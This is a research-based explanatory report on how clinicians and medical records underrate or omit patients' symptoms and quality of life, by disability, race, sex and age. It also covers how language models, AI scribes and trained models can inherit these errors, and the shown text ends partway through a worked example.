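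Albrecht and Devlieger attribute people's good quality of life to a balance they have found between body, mind and spirit and in their relationships. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the motor neurone disease ALS who use feeding tubes, disputes this. The study found that, when asked about their quality of life, participants described the good things they still experienced. They treated their disability as a fact of life and did not weigh it against those good things. If so, an observer who starts from the disability is answering a different question from the participants.

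These explanations predict different things, so a study could distinguish between them. Researchers would need to follow people from before an injury until several years after it, and have observers rate their quality of life at each stage.

- If adaptation is the cause, patients' scores should fall and then recover, and so should more concrete reports, such as how much of yesterday they spent feeling miserable.
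- If only patients' standards have changed, their overall scores should recover but the concrete reports should not. The gap should also shrink when patients and observers rate the same described lives and researchers use those ratings to align their scales.
- If observers are focusing on the impairment, their ratings should rise when they first think through the patient's whole day, while patients' own ratings stay the same.

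More than one of these explanations could be true. Adaptation or focusing would mean the observer is wrong about the patient's life, but if patients have changed the standard they use to rate their lives, both could be right.

### How each error harms patients

Clinicians who underrate symptoms may leave them untreated. Günther and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which cancer patients reported their symptoms online every week and the system alerted clinicians to problems. Compared with patients who had usual care, they had better quality of life after six months, went to hospital less often, stayed on treatment longer and lived longer. Other researchers criticised the trial's methods, but a later trial supported its findings.

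Doctors who underrate a patient's quality of life may withhold life-prolonging treatment. *Validated instruments used to measure attitudes of healthcare students and professionals* warns that doctors who assume a disabled patient already has a poor quality of life may delay aggressive treatment of a sudden illness. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some American states wrote rules for rationing ventilators and intensive care that explicitly excluded some disabled people. In March 2020, the federal health department's civil rights office warned against denying care on the basis of stereotypes or assessments of quality of life. Iezzoni and colleagues did not test whether the doctors in their survey treated disabled patients differently.

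The same patient can suffer from both errors. Iezzoni and colleagues describe doctors who wrongly believed that nobody with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury. These doctors refused to give pain relief for procedures such as a skin biopsy of the lower leg, which some patients found excruciating.

The direction of the error affects which treatments seem worthwhile. Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit by multiplying the years of life it adds by the EQ-5D value of those years. With the averages from the first row of the table, ten extra years count as 7.2 if patients rate their own health and 5.5 if proxies do, so a life-saving treatment seems about a quarter less valuable with proxy ratings. Overrating patients' health makes treatments for symptoms seem less valuable. If a doctor believes a patient's health is at 0.9 when it is really at 0.7, a drug that would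 raise it to 0.9 seems to do nothing.

More accurate ratings would not settle every dispute about rationing. *Disability, discrimination and death* considers a hospital that can treat only one of two newborns, one of whom would be unable to walk. It points out that the argument for choosing the other child need only assume that being able to walk is generally better, not that life in a wheelchair is not worth living.

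### Language models' estimates of quality of life

No study published by late 2026 seems to have compared a language model's estimates of patients' EQ-5D values with the patients' own answers. The closest tests concern life satisfaction in the general population.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on World Values Survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models predicted each person's life satisfaction from their answers on matters such as income, education and health. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression.

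People in poor health were less satisfied with their lives, but the models exaggerated the difference. This error disadvantages people who are ill and resembles the pessimism of observers in the disability paradox. The predictions could have been too low for people in poor health, too high for people in good health, or both. The models also exaggerated the effect of unemployment. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that models rely on how people write about illness and unemployment. People probably write about illness mostly as a misfortune.

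Newer models still make people seem too alike. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models and 93,901 people. Among people with similar incomes, predicted life satisfaction was 24% less spread out than real answers for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 60% less for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Some of this narrowing is unavoidable. A few facts about a person cannot reveal everything that affects their happiness, so even the best possible predictions would cluster around the average for similar people. This is harmless when estimating a group's average but not when judging one patient. A very satisfied woman with a severe disability would probably get a score close to the one the model typically predicts for disabled people, much as the ratings by Buchholz's carers moved towards the middle of the scale. Someone would have to ask her how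 satisfied she is to correct the score.

Models sometimes give extreme ratings rather than cautious ones. *The Average Patient* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models played patients with eating disorders. Their questionnaire scores bunched at the top of the scale and did not preserve the order of severity. *AccessEval* (2025) found that models' answers were more negative in tone when a question mentioned a disability, most of all for hearing impairments. But a negative tone is weak evidence that a model rates someone's quality of life as low, since an accurate answer about hearing loss will contain words such as "loss" and "difficulty".

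A model could also agree closely with people and still repeat their mistakes about disability. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choices predicted a person's choices better than another person's did. That might make such models attractive for valuing states of health, which health economists usually ask the public to do. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, for example, 1,200 adults said, in effect, how much length of life they would give up to avoid imaginary states of health. So even when patients answer the EQ-5D themselves, the formula that scores their answers reflects what other people imagine their health is like. A model that matched the public perfectly would repeat any failure to foresee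 how well people adapt to disability.

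## Which patients' pain is underrated most?

In the United States, the evidence of unequal ratings is strongest for Black patients, whose symptoms doctors miss more often than White patients' symptoms. In most large studies, women get slightly less pain relief than men who report the same pain, but findings conflict on whether clinicians also rate women's pain lower. Evidence on age is mixed, and there is little on income.

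Suppose Black patients at a hospital get fewer painkillers than White patients. The doctors may be recording a Black patient's pain of 8 out of 10 as a 5 and a White patient's 8 as a 7, which is a group gap in ratings. They may record both as a 7 but prescribe less to the Black patient, which is unequal treatment. Or the Black patients at that hospital may have milder injuries and less pain, in which case fewer painkillers would be appropriate. A model trained on the doctors' prescriptions would learn the difference in prescribing, whatever mix of these causes produced it.

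Differences in patients' pain can also hide unequal treatment. *Sex Disparities in Opioid Prescription and Administration on a Hospital Medicine Service* (Yang, Fang and Rambachan, 2024) examined 48,745 stays on the general medical wards of a San Francisco hospital. Women received opioids in 56% of their stays and men in 52%, but the women had reported more pain, and more of them were already taking opioids when they arrived. After adjustment for these and other differences, a woman's odds of receiving opioids were 13% lower than a man's, an odds ratio of 0.87. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.) The adjustment may overstate the gap, because it used each patient's average pain score for the whole stay, and poor pain relief would itself raise that average.

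### Race

*Identifying Patients Whose Symptoms Are Underrecognized During Treatment With Breast Radiotherapy* (2022) directly tests whether doctors miss some groups' symptoms more than others'. It covers 9,941 women who had radiotherapy at 29 practices in a Michigan network after breast cancer surgery. The researchers compared the women's questionnaires with the CTCAE grades that doctors gave within three days.

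| Symptom the woman reported | Number of reports | Share that doctors under-recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe pain | 6,781 | 31% |
| Frequent itching | 2,039 | 37% |
| Frequent swelling | 4,492 | 51% |
| Substantial fatigue | 2,079 | 19% |

Doctors under-recognised symptoms more often in Black women than in White women, with an odds ratio of 1.56 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 1.88). For women of other races, including Asian and American Indian women, the odds ratio was 1.52 (1.12 to 2.07). If doctors under-recognised symptoms in 50 of every 100 White women, an odds ratio of 1.56 would mean they did so in about 61 of every 100 otherwise similar Black women, which is about 22% more, not 56% more.

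The comparison starts from symptoms that the women themselves reported as substantial, so it does not depend on whether Black women have pain more often. The women also had the same disease and broadly the same treatment. But Black and White women may use the questionnaire differently. If Black women called milder pain "severe", doctors who judged everyone's pain correctly would seem to miss Black women's pain more often.

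The true gap could instead be larger than the Michigan figures suggest. In *Characterization of Clinical Symptoms by Race Among Women*, a study of breast cancer patients about to start chemotherapy, Black women reported less fatigue and distress than White women. The researchers suggest that some may have underreported their symptoms because they feared that racial bias would affect their doctor's decisions. If so, a Black woman who reports severe pain may be in more pain than a White woman who gives the same answer.

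*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier study in which doctors underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. On their own, these percentages are weaker evidence than the Michigan study, because Black patients tend to report more pain than White patients, and clinicians tend to underrate severe pain more than milder pain in patients of any race.

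Black patients also get less treatment for pain. In another study that Hoffman and colleagues cite, emergency doctors gave painkillers to 57% of Black patients and 74% of White patients with broken arms or legs, although the two groups reported similar pain. A study of nearly a million children with appendicitis found that Black children were less likely than White children to get any painkiller for moderate pain, and less likely to get opioids for severe pain.

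### False beliefs about biology

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether false beliefs about Black people's bodies might explain the gap. They recruited 418 American medical students and residents (doctors in training) and mainly analyzed the 222 who were White, born in the United States and native English speakers. Each trainee read two cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other White, and the researchers varied which patient had which problem. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a painkiller. The researchers counted an opioid as the accurate choice because at least eight of ten experienced doctors said they would prescribe one in each case.

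The trainees then judged 15 statements about biological differences, 11 of them false. About half rated at least one false statement possibly, probably or definitely true. For example, 42% of second-year students and 25% of residents accepted the false statement that Black people have thicker skin, and 14% of those students and 4% of residents accepted the false statement that Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive. But these figures include trainees who answered only "possibly true", and the average trainee accepted only about one of the 11 false statements.

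Trainees with more false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's and were 15 percentage points less likely to choose an accurate treatment for the Black patient. Trainees with fewer false beliefs than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their treatment choices did not differ significantly by race. The more a trainee's pain ratings favoured the White patient, the more their treatment choices tended to as well, with a correlation of 0.46.

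The experiment does not show that medical trainees in general rate Black patients' pain lower, because the two kinds of trainee roughly cancelled each other out. In a separate experiment, 92 White adults with no medical training did rate Black people's pain lower on average. Trainees with more false beliefs gave the White patient a higher score than other trainees did, but they did not give the Black patient a noticeably lower one. The treatment result is somewhat fragile, since it narrowly misses statistical significance under two of the alternative methods the researchers tried.

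The experiment cannot show that the beliefs caused the unequal ratings, either. Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment*, analysed the non-White trainees from the same study. These trainees accepted the false statements about as often as White trainees did, but those who accepted more of them did not rate or treat the Black patient differently. The group had only about 110 trainees, but its contrast with the White trainees was statistically significant. So a false belief about biology does not seem enough by itself to lower someone's rating of a Black patient's pain. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, later looked for the same link in language models.

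### Sex

In *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024), Mika Guzikevits and colleagues analysed 21,851 emergency department records from the United States and Israel. Doctors prescribed pain relief to women less often than to men, even after the researchers adjusted for the patients' own pain scores and many other differences. Both male and female doctors did this. Women also spent 30 minutes longer in the department than men. Nurses were 10% less likely to record women's pain scores, which makes comparisons between women and men with equal scores less reliable.

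According to Healio's *Women less likely to be prescribed pain medications* (2024), the researchers also gave 109 nurses a short description of a patient with back pain who rated the pain 9 out of 10. The versions differed only in whether the patient was a man or a woman. The nurses rated the woman's pain as less intense than the man's.

*The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (Schmidt, Busch and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in treatment in a larger group, 106,888 patients treated by German helicopter crews between 2012 and 2025. Men and women gave the same average pain score, 4.94 out of 10, but doctors gave painkillers to 66.9% of the men and 62.0% of the women, and opioids to 57.1% of the men and 50.0% of the women. Yet the women's recorded pain scores were no higher than the men's when the crews handed them over. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that women may respond differently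 to painkillers, that crews may have used other methods such as splinting or positioning, or that the recorded scores may be inaccurate. The study is therefore better evidence of a difference in treatment than of women being left in more pain.

Other evidence on sex is less consistent. Bernardes and Samulowitz (2026), in *On the contextuality of gender biases in pain care*, describe studies that found bias against women, against men or in neither direction. One meta-analysis found that clinicians underestimated pain most in studies where most patients were men, but those studies may differ from the others in other ways. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, no characteristic of emergency patients or their doctors, including sex, independently predicted underestimation. By contrast, eight of the nine studies in *Medical student perceptions of gender and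 pain* found that the patient's gender influenced how medical students judged pain.

Some of the inconsistency may arise because the direction of the bias depends on whether the pain has an obvious cause. In one experiment that Bernardes and Samulowitz describe, female nurses read about patients with low back pain. They found women's pain less credible than men's when the description gave no diagnostic evidence of a cause, but more credible and more disabling when it did. Similarly, in a study of five emergency departments, women waited longer than men for pain relief when they had abdominal pain, but not when they had a fracture. A study that averaged over both kinds of patient could show little or no gap.

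### Age and income

In the Michigan study, doctors missed symptoms more often in women under 50 than in women in their sixties, with an odds ratio of 1.35. In emergency departments, older patients may fare worse. According to *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing*, older women waited a median of 83 minutes for pain relief and older men 70, compared with 49 for younger women and 39 for younger men. The longer waits do not prove bias against older people, who may arrive with different problems.

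Age can also distort comparisons between men and women. In the same study, women waited 13% longer than men after adjusting for the first pain score, urgency and a few other factors. But the gap was only 1% among younger adults and 5% among older adults. The overall gap is probably larger than both because more of the women were older, and older patients waited longer. For men and women of similar age, the true gap is likely nearer 5% than 13%.

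Researchers have paid much less attention to income. Of the 21 articles in *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, only one described a patient's socioeconomic status. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) offers indirect evidence. It found that White and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain, and two further experiments traced this to ideas about status and hardship rather than race itself. If people assume that a hard life makes someone less sensitive to pain, clinicians may underrate poor White patients' pain too, but these experiments did not test that on real patients. Bernardes and Samulowitz also cite a study in which women with less education were less likely than other women to be referred to specialised pain rehabilitation, with no such pattern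 among men.

### Could something other than bias explain the gaps?

Each type of study rules out some alternative explanations but not others.

| Alternative explanation | Identical written cases | Doctors' and patients' ratings of the same symptom | Treatment records adjusted for pain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups report different levels of pain | Ruled out | Ruled out if the study compares equal reports | Mostly ruled out |
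| The groups use the pain scale differently | Not ruled out if clinicians try to correct for it | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| The groups have different diagnoses | Ruled out | Partly ruled out | Partly ruled out |
| The groups go to different hospitals | Ruled out | Ruled out within one hospital | Ruled out within one hospital |
| Clinicians are cautious about opioids | Ruled out for ratings, but not for drug choices | Ruled out | Partly ruled out if the study includes other painkillers |

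Diagnosis and severity seem to explain much of the German gap. About 61% of the men had injuries, compared with 51% of the women, and injured patients were much more likely to get opioids. In the raw figures, women's odds of getting an opioid were 25% lower than men's. After Schmidt and colleagues adjusted for injury, severity, age and the doctor's sex, they were about 10% lower. At that ratio, if 57% of men got opioids, about 55% of otherwise similar women would. "Injury" is a broad category, so a finer adjustment might shrink the gap further.

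Differences between hospitals matter particularly when comparing pain treatment by race. If Black patients more often go to hospitals that treat everyone's pain badly, they will get less relief even if each doctor treats all patients alike. Hoffman's experiment avoids this problem because each trainee judged both a Black and a White patient. The Michigan study covered 29 practices, but it used a multilevel model, which can account for differences between them.

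Caution about opioids probably explains part of the gap between men and women. In the German data, 12% of women and 10% of men got only non-opioid painkillers, so doctors may sometimes have given women a milder drug instead. But substitution can't explain the whole gap, because it would have left equal shares of men and women treated. Guzikevits and colleagues also found that women got fewer opioids and fewer non-opioid painkillers. In San Francisco, the gap in opioids disappeared when patients went home (odds ratio 0.98), though one might expect doctors to be most cautious then, because nobody supervises how patients take the drugs.

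Differences in how people use the pain scale are the hardest to rule out. In laboratory experiments, women are more sensitive to pain than men. This could mean that the same stimulus hurts them more, or that they choose higher numbers for the same feeling. A nurse who marks down a woman's 9 because she thinks women exaggerate is trying to correct for the second possibility, and an experiment with identical cases cannot show whether her correction is accurate. Researchers would need other evidence to compare with the patient's number, such as the damage an X-ray shows in a painful knee. Even a correction that was right for women on average would underrate the pain of any woman who used the scale as men do.

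## How much of what patients report reaches the medical record?

Medical records leave out many, and often most, of the symptoms that patients report on questionnaires, and diagnosis codes leave out more. Pain is a partial exception, because records sometimes include it for patients who report none.

Studies that compare patients' and clinicians' ratings usually have the clinician grade every symptom on a list. Clinicians don't do that in everyday care, so a model's developers have only what staff happened to write down. A symptom gets into their data only if the patient mentions it, the clinician takes it in, and someone puts it in the note. Many datasets contain codes instead of notes, so the symptom must also be coded. The studies of these steps cover different patients, so their percentages shouldn't be multiplied together.

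### Before anyone writes a note

Clinicians never hear about much of what patients feel. *Patients’ daily reporting of symptoms via mobile application* compared the symptoms patients entered daily in a phone app with those their doctors noted. Patients reported a median of 25 different symptoms each, and their doctors reported a median of seven. Doctors might reasonably ignore the two-thirds of patients' symptoms that never got worse than grade 1, but the gap was proportionally wider for symptoms that peaked at grade 2. Patients reported an average of 7.3 of these and doctors 1.4.

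Some symptoms never reach the record because patients don't mention them. According to *Electronic Symptom Reporting Between Patient and Provider*, a review of randomised trials, older patients leave out many symptoms during a consultation, and people report more symptoms, and more serious ones, to a computer than face to face or by phone. *Predictors of Concordance between Patient-Reported and Provider-Documented Symptoms* lists some likely reasons: patients think the symptom is to be expected, don't want to be a bother, or wait to be asked. Doctors don't always ask, and the review of trials cites research in which they drew out only about half of the medical information considered important.

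*Natural Language Processing Identifies Underdocumentation of Symptoms in Patients on Hemodialysis* (Dai, Wen and colleagues, 2025) helps show where patients' symptoms go unrecognised or unrecorded. The researchers surveyed 97 people on haemodialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood because the kidneys have failed, along with their doctors and nurses. Doctors recognised 51% of the symptoms patients reported, and nurses 63%. The researchers then wrote a program to find symptoms in the patients' records. It found 92% of the symptoms that human readers found in the same records, but only 58% of those patients had reported.

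The program read the records well, and most of the symptoms it did not find were absent from them. The records held about as much as the staff had recognised, which suggests that most of the missing symptoms were lost before anyone wrote the notes. When the program found no symptom, the patient had reported one 76% of the time, so a developer who takes a symptom's absence from the record to mean the patient did not have it would usually be wrong about patients like these. The results did not differ by sex or ethnicity, though 97 patients are too few to rule out a modest difference between groups.

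### What clinicians write down

Calanzani, Pannebakker and colleagues (2022), in *Who are the patients being offered the faecal immunochemical test*, studied 310 patients in the East of England whose general practitioners (GPs) had ordered a stool test that helps detect bowel cancer. Patients reported a median of five symptoms, and GPs recorded a median of one. Fatigue was among the worst-recorded symptoms. 57% of patients reported it, but GPs recorded it for only 11%. Kappa was zero, meaning that patients' reports and GPs' records of fatigue agreed no better than chance.

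These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The symptoms GPs recorded come from the test request form, and one symptom is enough to justify a test. Patients answered the questionnaire a median of 42 days after the laboratory processed the request, and they could have developed new symptoms by then.

GPs recorded rectal bleeding for only 12 of the 72 patients who reported it. This gap is harder to dismiss because national guidance at the time recommended the test for people *without* rectal bleeding, so a GP who knew about the bleeding had a reason to choose a different route. Some of these patients may never have told their GP, or the bleeding may have started later. Calanzani and colleagues warn that such gaps could worsen the performance of tools that estimate cancer risk from recorded symptoms.

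When something is missing from a patient's notes, a recording of the visit can show whether the patient mentioned it. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) filmed 49 visits with 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics and compared the transcripts with the notes written afterwards.

| Who raised the issue | Notes that fully covered medical issues | Notes that fully covered psychosocial issues |
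|---|---|---|
| Patient | 31% | 45% |
| Clinician | 49% | 92% |

The reviewers marked a note down if it left out even one aspect of what the patient or clinician had raised, so the 31% doesn't mean that the other 69% of patients' medical concerns were missing from the notes entirely. But clinicians were clearly more likely to record a topic they had raised themselves.

Only one of the 49 notes gave the status or severity of every problem in its assessment, and 19 gave it for none. A model trained on such notes might learn that a patient has back pain but not how bad it is. Nearly half of the notes also contained information the reviewers could not find in the transcript. Weiner and colleagues suspect it came from templates, which fill a note with ready-made text that the clinician may not check. Since these clinicians knew they were on camera, their ordinary notes may well be less complete.

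Symptoms seem more likely to be recorded when patients are near staff. In *Making Symptoms Visible*, a study of children with cancer, records mentioned severe pain in 62.5% of the cases where children reported it in hospital, but only 22% of the cases where they reported it at home. The records never mentioned tingling or numbness in the hands and feet. The children's scores did not go to their clinicians, so these results show roughly how much gets recorded when a questionnaire is used only for research.

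### Pain that patients did not report

In *Symptom Burden in Long-Term Survivors of Head and Neck Cancer*, Pocobelli, Ziebell and colleagues (2019) asked 42 people, five years after their diagnosis, about their symptoms in the past 24 hours. They also searched the previous six months of each person's chart for nine of these symptoms. For eight of the nine, the chart mentioned the symptom in only 4% to 36% of the patients who reported it. Twenty-nine patients reported a dry mouth, but only six of their charts mentioned it. Six months should have been long enough for clinicians to record a lasting symptom.

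Pain was different. The charts mentioned it for 12 of the 16 patients who reported it (75%), but also for 14 of the 26 who reported none. The long period the charts covered could explain this, since a patient might have had pain in March but none on the day of the survey in August.

The study of concordance in cancer patients covered 99 patients and found the same pattern with a much narrower window, one week either side of the questionnaire. Pain appeared in the records of 74% of patients, while 53% reported it. Swelling appeared in the records more than three times as often as patients reported it. Patients reported fatigue and poor sleep more often than these appeared in the records. The software that extracted symptoms from the notes made some mistakes, but it had matched human readers well enough that its mistakes are unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

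Clinicians may write about pain because they routinely ask about it, because they need to justify a prescription, or because a template carries it over from an old note. Whatever the reason, models trained to detect symptoms from such notes would find pain in too many people and miss fatigue in many who have it. This is consistent with the evidence that clinicians underrate pain, because a chart can mention pain in too many patients and still make severe pain sound moderate.

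In this study, the odds that a patient's record mostly agreed with their own answers were about three times as high for men as for women. This does not show that the records left out more of the women's symptoms, because records also listed symptoms that patients had not reported.

### From note to code

Hospitals label diagnoses and symptoms with standard codes, mainly for billing and lists of the patient's problems. Computers can count codes easily, so researchers often use them instead of notes. In *Comparing Patient Self-Reported Symptoms and SNOMED/ICD-10-CM Codes*, Castro, Crookes and colleagues compared codes with questionnaires that patients at a large Massachusetts health system completed before 427,329 check-ups and first visits between 2019 and 2021. The table shows nine of the 14 symptoms. The fourth column is the second divided by the third.

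| Symptom | Patients reported it | Clinicians coded it | Reports for each code | Share of reports with a matching code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pain | 28.5% | 7.7% | 3.7 | 18% |
| Sleep disturbance | 21.8% | 7.1% | 3.1 | 15% |
| Headaches | 15.0% | 6.2% | 2.4 | 24% |
| Anxiety | 11.2% | 17% | 0.7 | 46% |
| Depression | 9.5% | 10.7% | 0.9 | 37% |
| Constipation | 8.9% | 0.7% | 13 | 3% |
| Diarrhoea | 7.3% | 0.7% | 10 | 7% |
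| Chest pain | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.2 | 23% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.9% | 0.02% | 45 | 2% |

Even when a symptom isn't coded, the doctor may have known about it. A doctor who has diagnosed arthritis will probably code the arthritis but not the joint pain. Doctors may also discuss a patient's suicidal thoughts at length without coding them. A model that learns only from the codes can't distinguish these patients from patients without the symptoms.

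Anxiety and depression are coded more often than patients report them, probably because the code marks a diagnosis, which stays in the record after treatment has worked. Only 30% of patients with an anxiety code reported anxiety on the questionnaire. A model that used the code as its label would therefore count many people as anxious who did not currently feel anxious, and would miss more than half of those who did.

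Clinical notes contain many symptoms that are missing from the coded data. *Natural Language Processing for Improved Characterization of COVID-19 Symptoms* covered over 350,000 patients and found that up to 60% of the information on signs and symptoms was only in the free text. Without it, researchers would have missed 53% of the patients with digestive symptoms. *Artificial intelligence in chronic kidney disease management* cites a haemodialysis study in which software that read the notes detected 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the symptom, compared with 9% to 59% for codes. Developers can therefore recover many of the missing symptoms by training on the notes, but not those that nobody wrote down.

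Patients' own reports can be missing too. At the Massachusetts clinics, patients left the questionnaire unanswered at about 35% of visits overall, but at 47% of visits by Black patients and 58% of visits by people who did not speak English.

### Wording that casts doubt on the patient

A clinician who writes "she claims to have chest pain" instead of "she has chest pain" implies that they may not believe her. Clinicians also use "insists" and "adamant" in this way. "Poor historian", medical slang for someone who gives an unclear account of their illness, casts doubt on the patient's competence rather than their honesty.

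Medical Economics' *Study: Clinicians more often question credibility of Black patients in medical notes* describes how Johns Hopkins University researchers analyzed 13 million notes written about 1.5 million adults between 2016 and 2023. Clinicians used wording that questioned the patient's credibility in 0.82% of the notes. After adjustment for insurance, mental illness, use of an interpreter and other differences, notes about Black patients had 29% higher odds of containing such wording than notes about White patients. The odds were 16% higher for doubts about sincerity and 50% higher for doubts about competence. Notes about Asian patients had lower odds of containing such wording than notes about White patients. In notes about Hispanic patients, doubts about sincerity were less common but doubts about competence were more common.

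With a phrase this rare, 29% higher odds means only two or three extra notes per thousand. But the average patient in the study had more than eight notes, and one remark can affect many later visits because clinicians often read the record before they meet the patient. The researchers cite earlier work in which labels such as "poor historian" influenced how later clinicians interpreted symptoms. A clinician who has read that a patient exaggerates may discount the next pain score. The wording can also directly affect a language model that is given the note.

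### Do AI scribes keep more of the patient's account?

An AI scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts a note, which the clinician edits and signs. Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether these notes include more of the patient's symptoms than notes clinicians write themselves. They could, because the draft is based on a recording of everything the patient says aloud rather than on the clinician's memory.

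The most direct count, *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), found that GPs' notes contained 20% fewer symptoms when they used an AI scribe. It covered 535 consultations with 12 Dutch GPs, who worked for two days as usual and two days with the scribe. The notes made with the scribe contained fewer symptoms even though the section for the patient's account was 15% longer. They included more of the doctor's plans and more signs, meaning things the doctor can observe. The patients differed between the two periods, but adjusting for the type of complaint did not change the result. These GPs had never used a scribe before, and might correct its drafts better with practice.

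*Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026), a much larger study, used GPT-4o to estimate the level of psychiatric symptoms in 20,302 notes from Massachusetts. The level was higher in notes drafted by AI scribes than in notes by human scribes or by doctors alone, in all six areas the study covered. Yet the odds that the doctor made a referral, added a diagnosis or prescribed an antidepressant were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without any scribe. The AI may have recorded mild problems that needed no treatment, or doctors may have paid less attention to symptoms they had not written down themselves.

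Raters who compare whole notes disagree as well:

- In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness and clinicians' notes from the same 18 appointments scored 3.94.
- UW Medicine describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers worked from recordings of five simulated visits. Human notes scored higher for every visit. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, at 43.8 against 20.3 out of 50, according to HealthDay.

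The second comparison may make the scribes look worse than they are. NEJM Clinician points out that some recordings had accented speech, background noise or speakers in masks. The human note-takers also weren't running a clinic at the same time, so their notes may have been better than those doctors usually write.

AI scribes leave things out. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, mostly acted or written for research, and found omissions in 15% of the 565 notes, counting only errors that survived a hostile review by two AI models. In earlier audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Clinicians also leave things out of their notes. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), checked 98 clinician-written notes against their transcripts and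 found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most commonly a missing fact. This is a demanding standard, since a good short note can leave out some of what the patient said.

AI scribes might do more good by keeping clinicians' doubts about patients out of the record. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed at a Californian health system. They searched for 251 potentially stigmatising terms and found at least one in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Those totals mean little, because the most common term was "control", which is usually harmless, as in "blood pressure control". But some words that can suggest doubt were much more common in the final versions. "States", as in "patient states", rose from 360 uses to 1,674, and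 "apparently" rose from fewer than 40 to 1,148. Clinicians also added "poor historian" 11 times.

"States" can be a neutral way to show who said something, and a careful doctor may write "apparently" about a fact they couldn't check. But *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) also found that clinicians' edits to AI drafts added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. The AI draft may therefore sometimes be closer to what the patient said than the final note, and a hospital that keeps only the final note loses that draft.

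AI drafts can change the patient's words too. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician liked the translation, but a later reader might assume the patient had a more formal assessment than they did. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* notes that speech recognition is less accurate for groups poorly represented in its training data, which may create a gap between groups in how accurately patients' words are recorded.

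Hospitals could use a second AI model to check each draft against the transcript, but such checkers are much better at spotting false statements than missing ones. Fox and colleagues tested eight checker designs on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50% for guessing. An omission leaves no text for the checker to examine. Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the most sensitive version still flagged only 37% of the notes with something missing. Checking a note against the transcript also cannot recover a symptom that the patient never mentioned.

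## When does a model copy the errors in its training labels?

A model copies the errors that clinicians make consistently, because it learns the average label for patients who look alike in its data. Errors that vary at random between clinicians mostly cancel out. Even with correct labels, a model can underrate severe pain if its input notes are unreliable.

### Learning the average label

Developers often train a model to minimise squared error, which is the square of the difference between the model's output and the label. Suppose three patients have identical records, and the labels are their nurses' pain ratings of 5, 6 and 7. Because the records are identical, the model must give all three patients the same number. If it gives 6, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. If it gives 7, the total is 5. The total is lowest at 6, the average of the three ratings.

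The same holds for any set of labels. Let $R$ be the label, $x$ the inputs and $f$ the model's output. Among patients with inputs $x$, the average squared error is

$$E[(R-f)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(R \mid x) + (E[R \mid x] - f)^2$$

The first term is the variation in these patients' labels, which the model cannot change. The second is zero only when $f$ equals their average label, so training pushes the model towards that average, and more data lets it estimate the average more precisely. The formula does not include what the patient feels, so if $R$ is a clinician's rating, more data makes the model a better copy of the typical clinician.

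Kobayashi, Watanabe and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous visualization and validation of pain in critically ill patients*, built a model of this kind from 117,190 pain assessments by intensive care nurses at a Japanese hospital. The nurses scored patients on a checklist of pain behaviours, and the model uses heart rate, blood pressure and a few other inputs to predict whether the score will be 3 or more. The model ranks an assessment that met this threshold above one that did not about 90% of the time.

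The researchers suggest that a machine could eliminate differences between human raters, but it would remove only the random differences and keep any tendency the nurses share. When the model predicted pain, the nurse's score agreed only 28% of the time. The other 72% count as false alarms, though some of those patients may have been in pain that the nurse missed, which can't be checked without the patients' own scores. Many patients could presumably have rated their own pain, since they were awake and calm at about 43% of sedation checks.

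### A worked example

Suppose patients score their own pain, $P$, from 1 to 10. Clinicians record $R = 0.8P + 0.2$ for patients in group A, and half a point less for patients in group B. Suppose also that the records contain enough information for a model to work out both $P$ and the patient's group. After training on $R$, the model gives these outputs:
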